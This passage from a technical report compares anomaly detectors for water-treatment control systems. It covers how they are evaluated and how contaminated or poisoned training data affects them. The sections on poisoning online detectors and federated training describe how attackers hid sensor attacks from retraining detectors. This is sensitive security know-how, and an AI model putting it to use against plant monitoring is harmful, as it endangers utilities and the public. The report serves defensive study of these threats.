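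To get the residual, the software must search for the generator input that best reproduces each new stretch of data, which adds computation at run time. Li and colleagues first reduced the 51 columns with PCA because running the networks on all of them took a lot of computation.

An ordinary small autoencoder takes little computation to run once trained. One with a single hidden layer of 32 units needs about 3,300 multiplications per reading, similar to PCA. Most of the work is in choosing its size, training it and retraining it when the plant changes.

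### Recurrent networks that forecast

A recurrent network reads the data in time order and updates an internal memory at every step. It uses that memory to forecast the next reading:

memory(t) = f(memory(t−1), x(t))
forecast(t+1) = g(memory(t))
score(t+1) = |x(t+1) − forecast(t+1)| for each sensor.

Training adjusts f and g until the forecasts fit normal operation. The detector can then test each error separately or add the errors into a cumulative sum. The network can learn delays and sequences, such as a level starting to fall some time after a pump starts. It should therefore catch events in the wrong order, which methods that examine each row separately miss.

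The published results are encouraging but hard to compare. Inoue and colleagues describe an earlier detector for SWaT's first stage that applied a cumulative sum to prediction errors and caught nine of ten attacks with four false positives. Abdelaty and colleagues say that a recurrent network with a cumulative sum has a high false-positive rate and may need an expert to adjust its limits. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) tested a network on the whole plant and counted 29 of 36 attacks as detected, compared with 25 for an earlier method. An alarm could count as a detection up to 15 minutes after an attack had ended, which is a generous rule if operators need to intervene in time.

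Some devices are hard to forecast, and one earlier network gave them less weight. Abdelaty and colleagues found that this network missed many attacks. Their detector forecasts only the continuous sensor readings and stores past actuator states in a database.

The network may also stop detecting the stuck level sensor after a while. When the reading first freezes, the network should still forecast a rise, so the residual is large. If the network relies mainly on recent levels, it may soon start to forecast 500 mm, and the residual disappears. If it has learned to rely on the flows, it will keep forecasting a rise. A buyer can test for this by freezing one sensor in a copy of the records and checking how long the score stays high.

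### Graph networks and transformers

A graph network represents each sensor as a node and learns which sensors help to predict each other. It forecasts a sensor from its own past and that of its neighbours in the graph. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a well-known example, scales each sensor's forecast error by what is typical for that sensor and takes the largest:

score(t) = maxᵢ (|xᵢ(t) − forecastᵢ(t)| − medianᵢ) / spreadᵢ

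The median and spread are those of sensor i's forecast errors. This type of detector suits attacks that make one stage of a plant inconsistent with another, and its alarm can show which sensor deviated and which neighbours the forecast relied on. The graph may lack a relation that appears only in a rare operating mode, or include a link based on a coincidence in the training data. The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of sensors, so most designs keep only the few strongest links for each sensor.

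Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compare every reading in a window with every other. Each pair gets a weight, called attention, that determines how much one reading contributes to the forecast or reconstruction of the other. The anomaly score is again the forecast or reconstruction error. Because a transformer can link readings far apart in time, it may catch an attack whose effects reach a later stage after a long delay. Like an autoencoder, it can also reproduce an attack so well that the error stays low and the attack is missed. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the window length, so a window of 100 readings requires 10,000 and one of 1,000 requires a million.

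Sarfraz and colleagues tested whether this complexity improves detection. The table gives their F1 scores on SWaT and its sister plant WADI. TranAD is a transformer detector, and reading size is the magnitude of the row of readings treated as a vector.

| Method | SWaT | WADI (127 sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.833 | 0.501 |
| Small graph and recurrent network | 0.829 | 0.439 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 |
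| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.782 | 0.281 |
| Reading size | 0.782 | 0.281 |
| Learned range | 0.231 | 0.101 |
| Random guessing | 0.218 | 0.101 |

PCA has the highest score on both plants. Sarfraz and colleagues chose every threshold on the test data, which makes all the scores too high, but they treated the methods alike. GDN's score on SWaT ranged from 0.685 to 0.810 depending on how they scaled the errors.

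They then trained a linear model to imitate each neural network. On SWaT, the copy of GDN scored 0.808, almost the same as the original, and the copy of TranAD scored 0.800. The networks' ability to learn nonlinear relationships therefore added very little to detection on these data. The high score obtained from the size of the readings also suggests that many SWaT attacks are easy to spot, so a harder test might separate the methods more. For now, a supplier who offers a graph network or transformer should be able to show that it beats PCA on the buyer's own records.

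### Pretrained models and language models

The learned detectors described so far train on records from the plant they monitor. A pretrained time-series model instead learns from large collections of data from many fields and can then process a new series without further training (zero-shot use). *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) describes several, including Google's TimesFM, which learned by forecasting, and MOMENT, which learned by filling in hidden stretches of a series. Such a model would be attractive for a new plant with no past records to train on.

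In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) tested TimesFM on SWaT. They gave it the last 100 readings of each device, had it forecast the next 32 and added up the errors across devices. They report an F1 close to zero, even with the threshold that scored best on the test data. This result is hard to explain, because a threshold low enough to flag every reading would score about 0.2.

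In their other experiment, which is easier to interpret, Uray and colleagues fitted an isolation forest to the numbers that TimesFM computes internally for each stretch of data from normal operation. It scored 0.480, well below the 0.833 for PCA and even the 0.782 for reading size. They took the simple methods' scores from Sarfraz and colleagues, so the conditions were not identical, but the gap is large.

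Uray and colleagues' explanation resembles the stuck-sensor problem. TimesFM's forecast error jumped when an attack began, then fell almost to zero once all 100 readings in the window came from the attack, because the model had adapted to the new pattern. PCA keeps a fixed description of normal operation, so a long attack continues to stand out. The researchers suggest that TimesFM could be useful for marking when something changes.

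This result comes from testing one model on one plant, without fine-tuning. Uray and colleagues note that ChronosAD, which uses a different pretrained model, reports strong results on many benchmarks. They can't tell whether the difference comes from the model, the data or the final detector.

Models pretrained specifically for anomaly detection may do better. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) introduces one called TimeRCD and compares it with others on 16 datasets and four measures. Against detectors trained on the target data, it ranked first in 35 of the 64 comparisons. A simple baseline that tracks how much recent readings vary was competitive on several datasets. These results come from the model's developers and cover general benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how well TimeRCD would work in a water plant.

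The evidence for using language models as detectors is weaker. In *RATFM* (2025), GPT-4o received the readings as text and did worse than pretrained time-series models. *RATFM* suggests that GPT-4o struggled to find patterns in long strings of numbers. Newer models might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but they would need to be tested. *RATFM* also found that pretrained time-series models improved when given a similar example from past data, so even a short archive may help.

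No good evidence yet shows that pretrained models or language models beat simple methods on plant data under fair tests. Using a language model to help find invariants, as in *INVARLLM*, is safer because engineers can check each proposed relation before relying on it.

### Attacks missing from the training data

A supervised detector trains on examples labelled as normal or attack. It can use the same kinds of network, but it usually outputs an estimate of the probability that a reading belongs to an attack. Supervised detectors often score very well in published tests, above 99% in some papers, but those tests usually use the same types of attack that appeared in training.

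In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested how well three supervised detectors flag attacks that are missing from their training data. They used 274,628 network packets, including 35 types of attack in seven categories, from a small gas pipeline testbed with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. They trained each detector repeatedly, leaving out one category or type each time, and measured how many of the omitted attack packets it still flagged.

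Recall fell sharply for several categories of attack when the detectors had not trained on them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 97.8% of packets that changed the controller's parameters when it had trained on such attacks, and 2.2% when it had not. For commands that changed the state of equipment, a recurrent network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at precision would not notice the problem.

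The random forest and the recurrent network still caught nearly all the packets with malicious function codes when they had not been trained on them. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes a similar attack that used an otherwise unused function code, and notes that a simple rule would catch it too. False pressure readings were harder to detect. Kus and colleagues found that the detectors could recognise impossible values without specific training, but often missed an attack whose false values stayed mostly within the normal range.

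Training on more attack examples mainly helps a detector recognise the attacks in those examples. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* found that recall rose roughly in proportion to the number of attack samples, a sign that the detectors were memorising particular cases. Few plants could supply enough samples to reach high recall this way.

Normal-only training avoids this dependence on past attacks but causes more false alarms. Wang, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Guardians of ICS*, compared five supervised and six unsupervised methods on SWaT, focusing on unknown attacks. The unsupervised methods had better recall but lower precision and more false alarms. This would be expected if supervised detectors flag what resembles a past attack and normal-only detectors flag anything unfamiliar.

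Training only on normal data is therefore the better starting point for most plants, if staff can handle the alarms. The plant can then add a supervised detector to recognise attacks for which it has good examples.

### Choosing a method

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no family of detectors is best everywhere, and undetected faults or attacks in the training data can weaken any learned method. A plant can start with invariants and PCA, then add a more complex method if that method catches something they miss in the plant's own records. The table's advice is based on the evidence above and on how each method works.

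| Method | Consider it when | What it tends to miss | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant with cumulative sum | An engineer can state the relation, as for a tank | Errors smaller than the noise allowance, consistent false readings | Very low, but finding invariants takes time |
| PCA | Many sensors vary together in roughly linear ways | Unusual values in the usual proportions, curved relations | Very low |
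| Isolation forest | There are many records and little time for tuning | Readings that are wrong only in relation to each other | Low |
| One-class support vector machine | The training set is small and relations are curved | Attacks inside a loose boundary | Grows with the training set |
| Nearest neighbour or local density | The archive covers the plant's separate operating modes | Attacks that imitate a recorded state | High with a large archive |
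| Autoencoder | PCA leaves large errors because relations are curved | Attacks that the network can rebuild | Low after training |
| Recurrent forecaster | The order and timing of events matter | Long attacks to which the forecast adapts | Moderate |
| Graph network | Staff need to see which sensors disagree | Relations absent from the learned graph | Moderate to high |
| Transformer | Effects appear after long delays | Attacks that the network can reproduce | High for long windows |
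| Pretrained model | There is little or no archive, or the aim is to mark changes | Long attacks after their first minutes | High, usually with a graphics card |
| Supervised detector | Good labelled examples of known attacks exist | New types of attack | Low to moderate, but labels are expensive |

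## Collecting training data and keeping it clean

Errors in a plant's past records carry over into the detector trained on them. Engineers assemble training data from historian exports, archived sensor readings, alarm logs and operators' notes. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* points out that an error in any of these can reach the detector without affecting the running plant. Nobody is likely to notice the error until the detector misses an anomaly or raises too many alarms.

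### Preparing the data

The order of the steps matters. For example, staff can't cut out a maintenance period accurately until the clocks agree.

1. Choose a period that covers every operating mode, including backwashes, standby pumps, restarts and seasonal changes in demand. If a mode is missing, the detector will raise false alarms whenever the plant enters it, as with SWaT's standby pump P-102. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* leaves out the first six hours of the SWaT recording because the plant was still starting up. A detector trained that way will probably raise alarms at the next restart.

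2. Align the clocks. Suppose staff log an attack from 10:00 to 10:20, but the historian's clock is five minutes slow. If they delete 10:00 to 10:20 from the historian's records, the first five minutes of the attack (300 one-second rows) stay in the data as normal operation. The detector may later miss a similar attack. Clocks that disagree between devices cause a different problem: a tank may appear to fill before its valve opens, so the detector learns a looser relation between the two and overlooks small contradictions.

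3. Remove maintenance, known faults and past attacks, using work orders and alarm logs to find them. A detector trained on readings from a defective flow sensor will treat the same defect as normal when it returns. Some sensors may be too unstable to use at all. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* excludes SWaT's chemical analysers, whose baselines shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. The detector then can't notice tampering that shows only in those readings.

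4. Split the data in time order and fit the scaling on the training part only. Scaling puts sensors with different units on a common range, usually with the formula

   scaled reading = (reading − lowest in training) / (highest in training − lowest in training).

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) scaled SWaT's readings this way, and a false tank level in one attack came out at 1.814. If the scale had been fitted with that attack included, the false level would have become 1.0 and the normal readings would have filled only the lowest 55% of the range. When test data is used during preparation, the detector usually does worse in service than it did in testing. A random split has a similar effect, because it puts readings taken one second apart into both training and test data.

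5. Record where each file came from: who exported it, from which system, when, and what they removed. Otherwise, if someone merges an export from an attack exercise into the archive, staff may see the detector miss an attack and have no way to trace the cause.

6. Freeze a copy of the data and the trained detector, and store a hash of each somewhere else. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Without a frozen copy, staff who suspect a retrained detector have no earlier version to compare it with or return to.

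### Drift and retraining

Drift, a gradual change in normal operation, makes a detector less accurate if it isn't retrained. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite tests on two recordings made at different times in the same test plant. The plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one. Retraining solved the problem. They also mention an industrial boiler whose flow predictor needs retraining because operators vary how they feed the boiler.

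Automatic retraining can teach a detector to accept a fault that grows slowly. Suppose a dirty level sensor reads a further 15 mm too low each week, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 20 mm from its prediction. A detector that is never retrained raises an alarm in the second week, when the error reaches 30 mm. If the detector is retrained every week on readings that raised no alarm, its predictions match last week's readings, so each week's difference is only 15 mm and there is no alarm. After ten weeks the sensor is 150 mm off and the detector treats this as normal. An attacker who controls the sensor could produce the same pattern.

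A detector that is never updated raises false alarms as the plant changes, while one that updates itself can learn to treat a fault or an attack as normal. A reasonable compromise is to retrain on a schedule, with a person approving the new data, and to keep the old detector running unchanged alongside the new one. If the old detector raises an alarm and the new one doesn't, someone should find out what changed. A new pump or a seasonal rise in demand is a good reason to accept the new version. Staff should also test both versions on the same recorded attacks before switching.

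### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* reported how much damage contaminated training data does to eleven detectors on SWaT. All eleven used normal-only training. The researchers worked with 449,919 rows from 44 devices, about 12% of them attack readings, and contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

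- random injection, which adds randomly chosen attack rows as if they were normal;
- similarity-targeted injection, which adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row;
- feature noise, which adds small random errors to some of the normal rows.

They contaminated 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the training data, measured against its clean size, and repeated each test with three random seeds. They kept the threshold-selection and final test data clean. The table gives each detector's F1 after clean training and its largest drop in F1 across the 12 combinations of contamination method and amount.

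| Detector | What it compares a reading with | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a recurrent network) | Its reconstruction of a 30-reading window | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | The 20 nearest training rows | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | The 10 nearest training rows | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Its reconstruction of the reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
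| Nearest neighbour | The fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | A boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | The directions in which sensors vary together | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | How common each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Eight clusters of training rows | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Random cuts through the data | 0.733 | 0.000 |
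| Minimum covariance determinant | The centre and spread of the most typical rows | 0.726 | 0.126 |

With 1% random injection, the smallest amount tested, four of the five detectors that did best on clean data lost roughly half their score or more. The LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, the local outlier factor from 0.876 to about 0.398, nearest neighbour from 0.848 to 0.335, and the angle-based detector from 0.874 to 0.305. At their worst, the three neighbour-based detectors scored about 0.2, compared with 0.22 for flagging every reading in the test.

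PCA never lost more than 0.045, and the isolation forest lost nothing. But even when trained on clean data, PCA missed 31% of attack readings and the isolation forest missed 42%.

Neighbour-based methods fail first because a few attack rows in the training data are enough to distort their scores. A 1% injection adds about 2,800 attack rows to 277,000 normal ones. These methods trained on a random sample of 50,000 rows, about 500 of which would be attack rows. During a long attack the plant often stays in much the same state for minutes, so rows from one attack lie close together. The nearest-neighbour detector needs only five similar rows to score another reading from that attack as normal, regardless of the 49,500 normal rows in the sample.

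If 1% of the training rows are attack rows, they usually change PCA little, because it fits its directions to all the rows at once. Each tree in the isolation forest grows from 256 rows, of which two or three would be attack rows.

Similarity-targeted injection mostly did less harm at low doses, probably because rows near the overall average don't resemble the test attacks. At a 10% dose, the harm became severe for the neighbour-based methods. Feature noise had little effect, but the researchers tested only one small size of random error. This result doesn't show how the methods would cope with a sensor that always reads too low.

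The test design may exaggerate the collapse. Most of the detectors used a random split, so the injected rows and the test rows came from the same attacks, sometimes seconds apart. The result therefore shows that a detector can learn to accept an attack it has already seen, but it is weaker evidence that a detector would accept a new one. The LSTM autoencoder used a split in time order, but its injected rows came from a random 70% of all attack rows, so some of them probably appeared in its test data too.

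The study also covers only one plant, and the researchers tuned the neural networks much more thoroughly than most of the other methods. They did not simulate an attacker who designs the contamination to do the most damage. Rubinstein and colleagues had already shown that deliberate poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors, so PCA's stability here is better evidence that it tolerates careless record-keeping than that it can withstand a skilled attacker.

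A buyer should ask how a detector performs after someone mixes a few attack readings into its training data, since its score on clean data doesn't show this. Operators who prefer a neighbour-based method could first screen their archived data with PCA and process invariants, then have someone check the flagged rows.

### Poisoning a detector that retrains on live data

The contamination in the eleven-detector study went straight into the archive. Contaminating the training data is harder when a detector retrains only on live readings that raised no alarm, because every false reading has to pass as normal when it arrives. Kravchik and various co-authors examined this case in three papers. They assumed that the attacker controls one sensor, knows everything about the detector, and wants a later attack to go unnoticed. They also assumed that the PLC and the detector both receive the false readings.

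In the first paper, Kravchik and Shabtai found poisoning difficult. They tried to hide ten SWaT attacks from an autoencoder and succeeded with four, each only at a reduced size. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving its threshold stopped the fourth. In tests on artificial signals, the amount of false data an attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the training set, so training on a long archive gives some protection.

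Kravchik and colleagues had more success in their next study. They simulated seven SWaT attacks on tank-level sensors by altering normal data, and hid all seven at every window length they tried. When they halved the threshold, one attack, a slow false fall in a tank's level, stayed hidden only with a window of two readings. The two studies used different methods to build attacks, scale data and retrain detectors, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Each detector in the second study also monitored only three or four devices, and monitoring more had helped in the first study.

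The second study tested three defences:

- Lowering the threshold made the attacker supply more false data and stopped many of the attacks. On SWaT the researchers could cut it to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms, but a noisier plant may not have that much room.
- Longer windows also made poisoning harder. They reduced the detector's average F1 on all the SWaT attacks from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
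- Two detectors with different window lengths ran side by side, and either could raise an alarm. On artificial signals, hiding a large attack took eight false sequences against one detector and five against the other, but 62 against both together.

All three raise the attacker's costs, and none rules poisoning out.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to WADI, BATADAL (a simulated city water network) and a simulated chemical plant. The chemical plant was the most realistic test because its controllers reacted to the false readings. Their reactions changed other readings, which could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early.

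The researchers hid all four of their attacks on the chemical plant, but only after training extra models to predict how the plant would respond. Three attacks raised no alarms. The fourth raised some just before the plant shut down, too late to help. An outsider would need detailed knowledge of the process and probably an accurate simulator to do the same.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with false data designed to fool an autoencoder. The false data didn't hide any of the attacks, although it lowered the residual by a similar amount. This is a reason to run two different kinds of detector together. But a plant shouldn't rely on keeping its detectors' design secret, because the false data still brought the attacks closer to going unnoticed.

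Most plants should secure their archives first, because contaminating an archive takes much less skill than poisoning a detector through live readings, and it can happen by accident. For a detector that retrains on live data, the most useful precautions are excluding readings that raised alarms, including related sensors and running a frozen version in parallel.

### Training shared between utilities

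A single plant may have too few records to cover every operating mode, and utilities are often unwilling or unable to share theirs. Federated learning lets them train one detector without pooling data. A coordinator sends the current model to every utility. Each one trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. In the simplest version the coordinator averages them,

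new model = old model + average of the utilities' changes,

and the process repeats, 25 times in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*.

Since the coordinator never sees the records, a dishonest utility, or an intruder who controls one utility's historian, can train on attack readings and present them as normal. When three of ten participants did this with recorded attacks in the paper's experiments, the shared autoencoder's recall on the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. Its overall F1 hardly reflects this kind of damage, so participants should check recall separately for each type of attack after every update.

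A common defence is to ignore or limit changes that differ too much from the others. This works poorly because honest utilities also differ from each other, and changes learned from false data can look ordinary. Of seven rules for combining changes, four accepted 73% to 100% of the changes learned from false data. A rule that compares each change with the coordinator's own clean data accepted only 8% to 11%, but the coordinator must have such data.

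In September 2026, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* proposed checking the training data against process invariants. The coordinator rejects a contribution if more than 1% of its rows violate any invariant. To keep its records private, a utility sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. The prototype took 12 seconds to produce a proof covering 32 rows sampled from 1,024.

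The check rejected none of 25 honest sets of training data. On SWaT and BATADAL, it rejected every contribution in which the researchers had falsified readings so that devices no longer agreed. They then simulated dishonest participants who knew the invariants and adjusted their false data to satisfy them. The check accepted 38 of 60 such contributions, but it still prevented an estimated 78% of the damage to recall (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Part of this benefit arose because adjusting the false data distorted it and made it less effective.

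These results come with several reservations:

- The nine invariants used for SWaT covered 20 of its 35 recorded stretches of attack. The researchers had started with five and loosened their criteria after those missed a ten-hour attack, so the wider set partly reflects knowledge of the test.
- Coverage depends on metering. At WADI the software found no reliable tank balances, and its invariants covered only 3 of 14 attacks.
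- A dishonest utility can submit honest data for the check and train on something else, because the proof does not link the two.
- The ten "utilities" on SWaT were ten slices of one plant's record. Real utilities have different equipment and would need different invariants.

A single plant can run the same check on its own data before retraining, without any cryptography. On SWaT, at most 0.51% of the rows in any honest set violated the invariants, so a much higher rate would be a good reason to look for a fault, a clock error or tampering.

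### Requests to delete training data

Removing data can also damage a detector. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records from a trained model. Researchers first studied it as a way to honour privacy requests. A household might ask a power company to delete its meter readings, or a utility might leave a shared training scheme and withdraw its contribution.

An attacker could use such requests to remove a particular kind of record. If the records of one operating mode disappear, a detector trained only on normal data will give false alarms in that mode, and staff may respond by raising the threshold. If the examples of one attack disappear, a supervised detector may stop recognising it.

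The closest experiments involve changed labels. *Robust Industrial Cyber-Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings and Hybrid SNN–XGBoost* (Kamoona, Koushkbaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "unlearning attack" on supervised power-grid detectors, in which the attacker relabels examples of one type of attack before the detector is next retrained. It cites an earlier finding by Paphitis and colleagues that relabelling 10% to 20% of the examples substantially weakened detection of that type but barely changed overall accuracy. Deleting the same examples would probably do less harm, because it adds no false information.

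Kamoona and colleagues propose a detector in two parts. The first is a neural network that is trained once on verified data and then frozen, with its hash stored in secure hardware. The second is a classifier that uses the network's output, and only this part is retrained. When 10% of the targeted examples were relabelled, the detector's F1 averaged over all classes fell by only 0.9%. Detection of the targeted type collapsed when 70% were relabelled, compared with 60% for ordinary models. This higher threshold matters little in practice, because someone who can relabel 60% of the examples already controls the archive. The frozen network also can't adapt to drift.

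Staff should handle a deletion request like any other change to the training data. They need to verify who is asking, record what they remove, and check whether the deletions are concentrated in one operating mode or type of attack. Before replacing the current detector, they can retrain a separate copy and compare the two on false alarms in each mode and recall for each attack. If a valid request also covers the frozen copy of the data, staff have to make a new frozen copy and record how it differs from the old one.

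## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector, so operators can't assume the precision reported in a published test will hold at their plant. Suppose a detector gives one score a minute, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The table shows how it would perform on data where about 12% of readings are from attacks, as in SWaT, and in a plant with one 60-minute attack a year.

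| | SWaT's attack share, 10,000 readings | One attack a year, 525,600 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings | 1,200 | 60 |
| Attack readings flagged (80%) | 960 | 48 |
| Normal readings | 8,800 | 525,540 |
| Normal readings flagged (0.5%) | 44 | 2,628 |
| Precision | 960 / 1,004 = 96% | 48 / 2,676 = 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. In the plant it flags 7.2 normal minutes a day (1,440 × 0.005), and 98 of every 100 flagged minutes are false alarms. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to 48 / 525,540, or about one in 11,000 normal minutes.

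Sources differ slightly on SWaT's attack share. *Beyond Sharing* (2023) gives 11.98%, while *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) gives 12.33%. The precision rounds to 96% with either figure.

### Grouping flagged minutes into alarms

Staff investigate alarms, and one alarm can cover many flagged minutes. If the 7.2 falsely flagged minutes a day are scattered, staff get about 50 false alarms a week. If they come in runs of 12 minutes and the software merges each run into one alarm, staff get about four.

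Merging reduces the workload but doesn't improve precision. In a year, the detector would raise 219 false alarms and one true one, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be an attack. A weekly count of false alarms is more useful to a manager than precision because it measures how much work the detector creates.

The number of false alarms reported depends on how alerts are merged. EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013), a test of five detectors on data from US water utilities, counted alerts less than 30 minutes apart as one. A supplier who merges all of a day's alerts into one will never report more than seven false alarms a week, even for a detector that alarms constantly. Long merged alarms can also hide an attack that starts during a false alarm.

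### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the example detector's false positive rate to 0.05% and its recall to 60%. The detector then flags 263 normal minutes a year, about five a week, and 36 of the 60 attack minutes, so its precision rises to 12%.

A higher threshold can also delay the alarm. In the earlier example of a stuck level sensor, the cumulative sum grew by 5.33 mm a minute and passed a 20 mm threshold in the fourth minute. With a 40 mm threshold, the alarm would come in the eighth minute.

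An engineer can set the threshold according to how many false alarms staff can investigate. If they can handle two a week, the engineer can run the detector over eight weeks of normal records that it did not train on, merge the flagged readings into alarms, and pick the lowest threshold that gives no more than 16. This method needs no attack data, so it suits detectors trained only on normal records. An unnoticed fault in those eight weeks would push the threshold too high, so the records need the same cleaning as training data.

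The engineer then measures which attacks the detector catches at that threshold. If it misses too many, the plant needs a better detector or more staff to follow up alarms. The engineer should recalculate the threshold after every retraining, because the new scores may be on a different scale.

### Point adjustment

Many published F1 scores are too high because of a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as flagged. The reasoning is that one alarm may be enough for staff to act.

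Suppose a test has 100 readings, ten of which belong to a single attack. The detector flags one of those ten and two normal readings.

| | Ordinary scoring | After point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 / 10 = 0.10 | 10 / 10 = 1.00 |
| Precision | 1 / 3 = 0.33 | 10 / 12 = 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The adjusted recall is defensible because the detector raised an alarm during the attack, but the adjusted precision is not, since two of the three flagged readings were still false alarms. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the same rule raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

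The rule rewards random alarms when attacks are long. If a detector flags each reading at random with probability p, its chance of hitting an attack of L readings at least once is

chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − p)^L.

A detector that flags each reading at random with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of flagging at least one reading in a ten-reading attack, and a 99.8% chance in a ten-minute attack recorded once a second. Point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. On data where 12% of readings belong to ten-minute attacks, this random detector would have an F1 of 0.02 with ordinary scoring and 0.96 after point adjustment.

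In 2022, Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem mathematically and on five public datasets, including SWaT and WADI. Attacks and faults in such datasets typically last 100 to 5,000 readings. After adjustment, random scores matched or beat most of the published detectors. The researchers also found a correlation of −0.59 between adjusted and ordinary F1 scores for a handful of methods on SWaT. With so few methods, this is weak evidence that the two measures disagree in general, but it gives no support for ranking detectors by adjusted scores.

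Kim and colleagues found a second problem, which remains even when point adjustment isn't used. An untrained neural network with random weights scored about as well as several published detectors. Such a network outputs values close to zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the readings. This fits the earlier finding that reading size alone scores 0.782 on SWaT. Kim and colleagues recommend an untrained network as a baseline that any new detector should beat.

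Several other rules keep the idea that one timely alarm can be enough, but are harder to exploit:

- **A minimum share.** Kim and colleagues propose adjusting an attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K = 20, the ten-reading attack above would get no adjustment, because the detector flagged only 10% of it.
- **Separate counts.** *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score, which takes recall over attacks and precision over individual readings. In the example, recall is 1.00, precision is 0.33 and the score is 0.50.
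- **A time limit.** *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes counting an attack as found only if the alarm comes within k readings of its start.
- **One count per attack.** *TimeSeriesBench* also describes a version that gives each attack equal weight regardless of its length. A single long attack then can't hide several false alarms.

A plant can calculate the time limit from its equipment. Suppose a tank has 300 mm of spare height and fills at 8.33 mm a minute, so it overflows after 36 minutes. If a worker needs 20 minutes to reach it and close the valve, an alarm is useful only in the first 16 minutes.

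### Thresholds and splits that use the test data

Many researchers, including Sarfraz and colleagues, choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data. A plant's operators can't do this because they don't know in advance which readings are attacks, so the resulting score is an upper limit on the F1 they could expect.

Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could exploit the measures proposed to replace point adjustment, using six general benchmarks, none from a water plant. With a single random run, no measure was easy to exploit. Affiliation-F1 scores alarms by how close in time they are to an attack. On that measure, the best of three random runs came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the data series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Scores on measures based on precision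 and recall across all thresholds barely rose with more runs, so these measures are safer when a supplier may have run many trials.

Splitting readings at random between the training and test sets also makes a detector look better than it is. If a researcher puts 80% of one-second readings into the training set at random, 96% of the test readings will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). A supervised detector will appear to recognise new attacks, and a normal-only detector will appear to raise few false alarms.

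One argument for shuffling normal data between training and tuning is that the last days of SWaT's normal recording differ from the earlier ones. Researchers who tune a model only on the last days may choose settings that fit those days too closely. But the final test data should still come from a later period, because a detector in service always handles readings from after its training.

Gümüş and colleagues split their data by time, and their best F1 scores were 0.509 on SWaT and 0.620 on BATADAL, the simulated water network. Time-ordered splits are not the only possible reason for such modest scores, but a buyer should be suspicious of scores near 1.0 from a test that used random splits.

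### Defects in the test sets

Better scoring can't correct a poor test set. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, NASA and others and identified four flaws:

- **Easy problems.** One line of code solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark.
- **Too many anomalies.** In some NASA series, a single anomaly fills more than half the test data.
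- **Wrong labels.** In one Yahoo series, a brief drop counts as an anomaly, while an almost identical drop elsewhere counts as normal.
- **Anomalies near the end.** Many recordings stop when the equipment fails, so a detector that always picks the last readings does well.

Wu and Keogh's result shows that a high score on the Yahoo data is poor evidence for a complicated method. It doesn't show that one line of code would work unattended, because they used the labels to choose the settings of their one-line detectors. They did not study the water datasets, but at least two of the flaws apply to SWaT. About 12% of its test readings are attacks, and its labels contain errors. Some of the listed attacks did not work as the researchers intended, and others have the wrong start or end time. If a detector correctly raises no alarm during a failed attack, its recall still falls because the labels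 count that attack as missed.

Three other public datasets are common in tests of industrial detectors.

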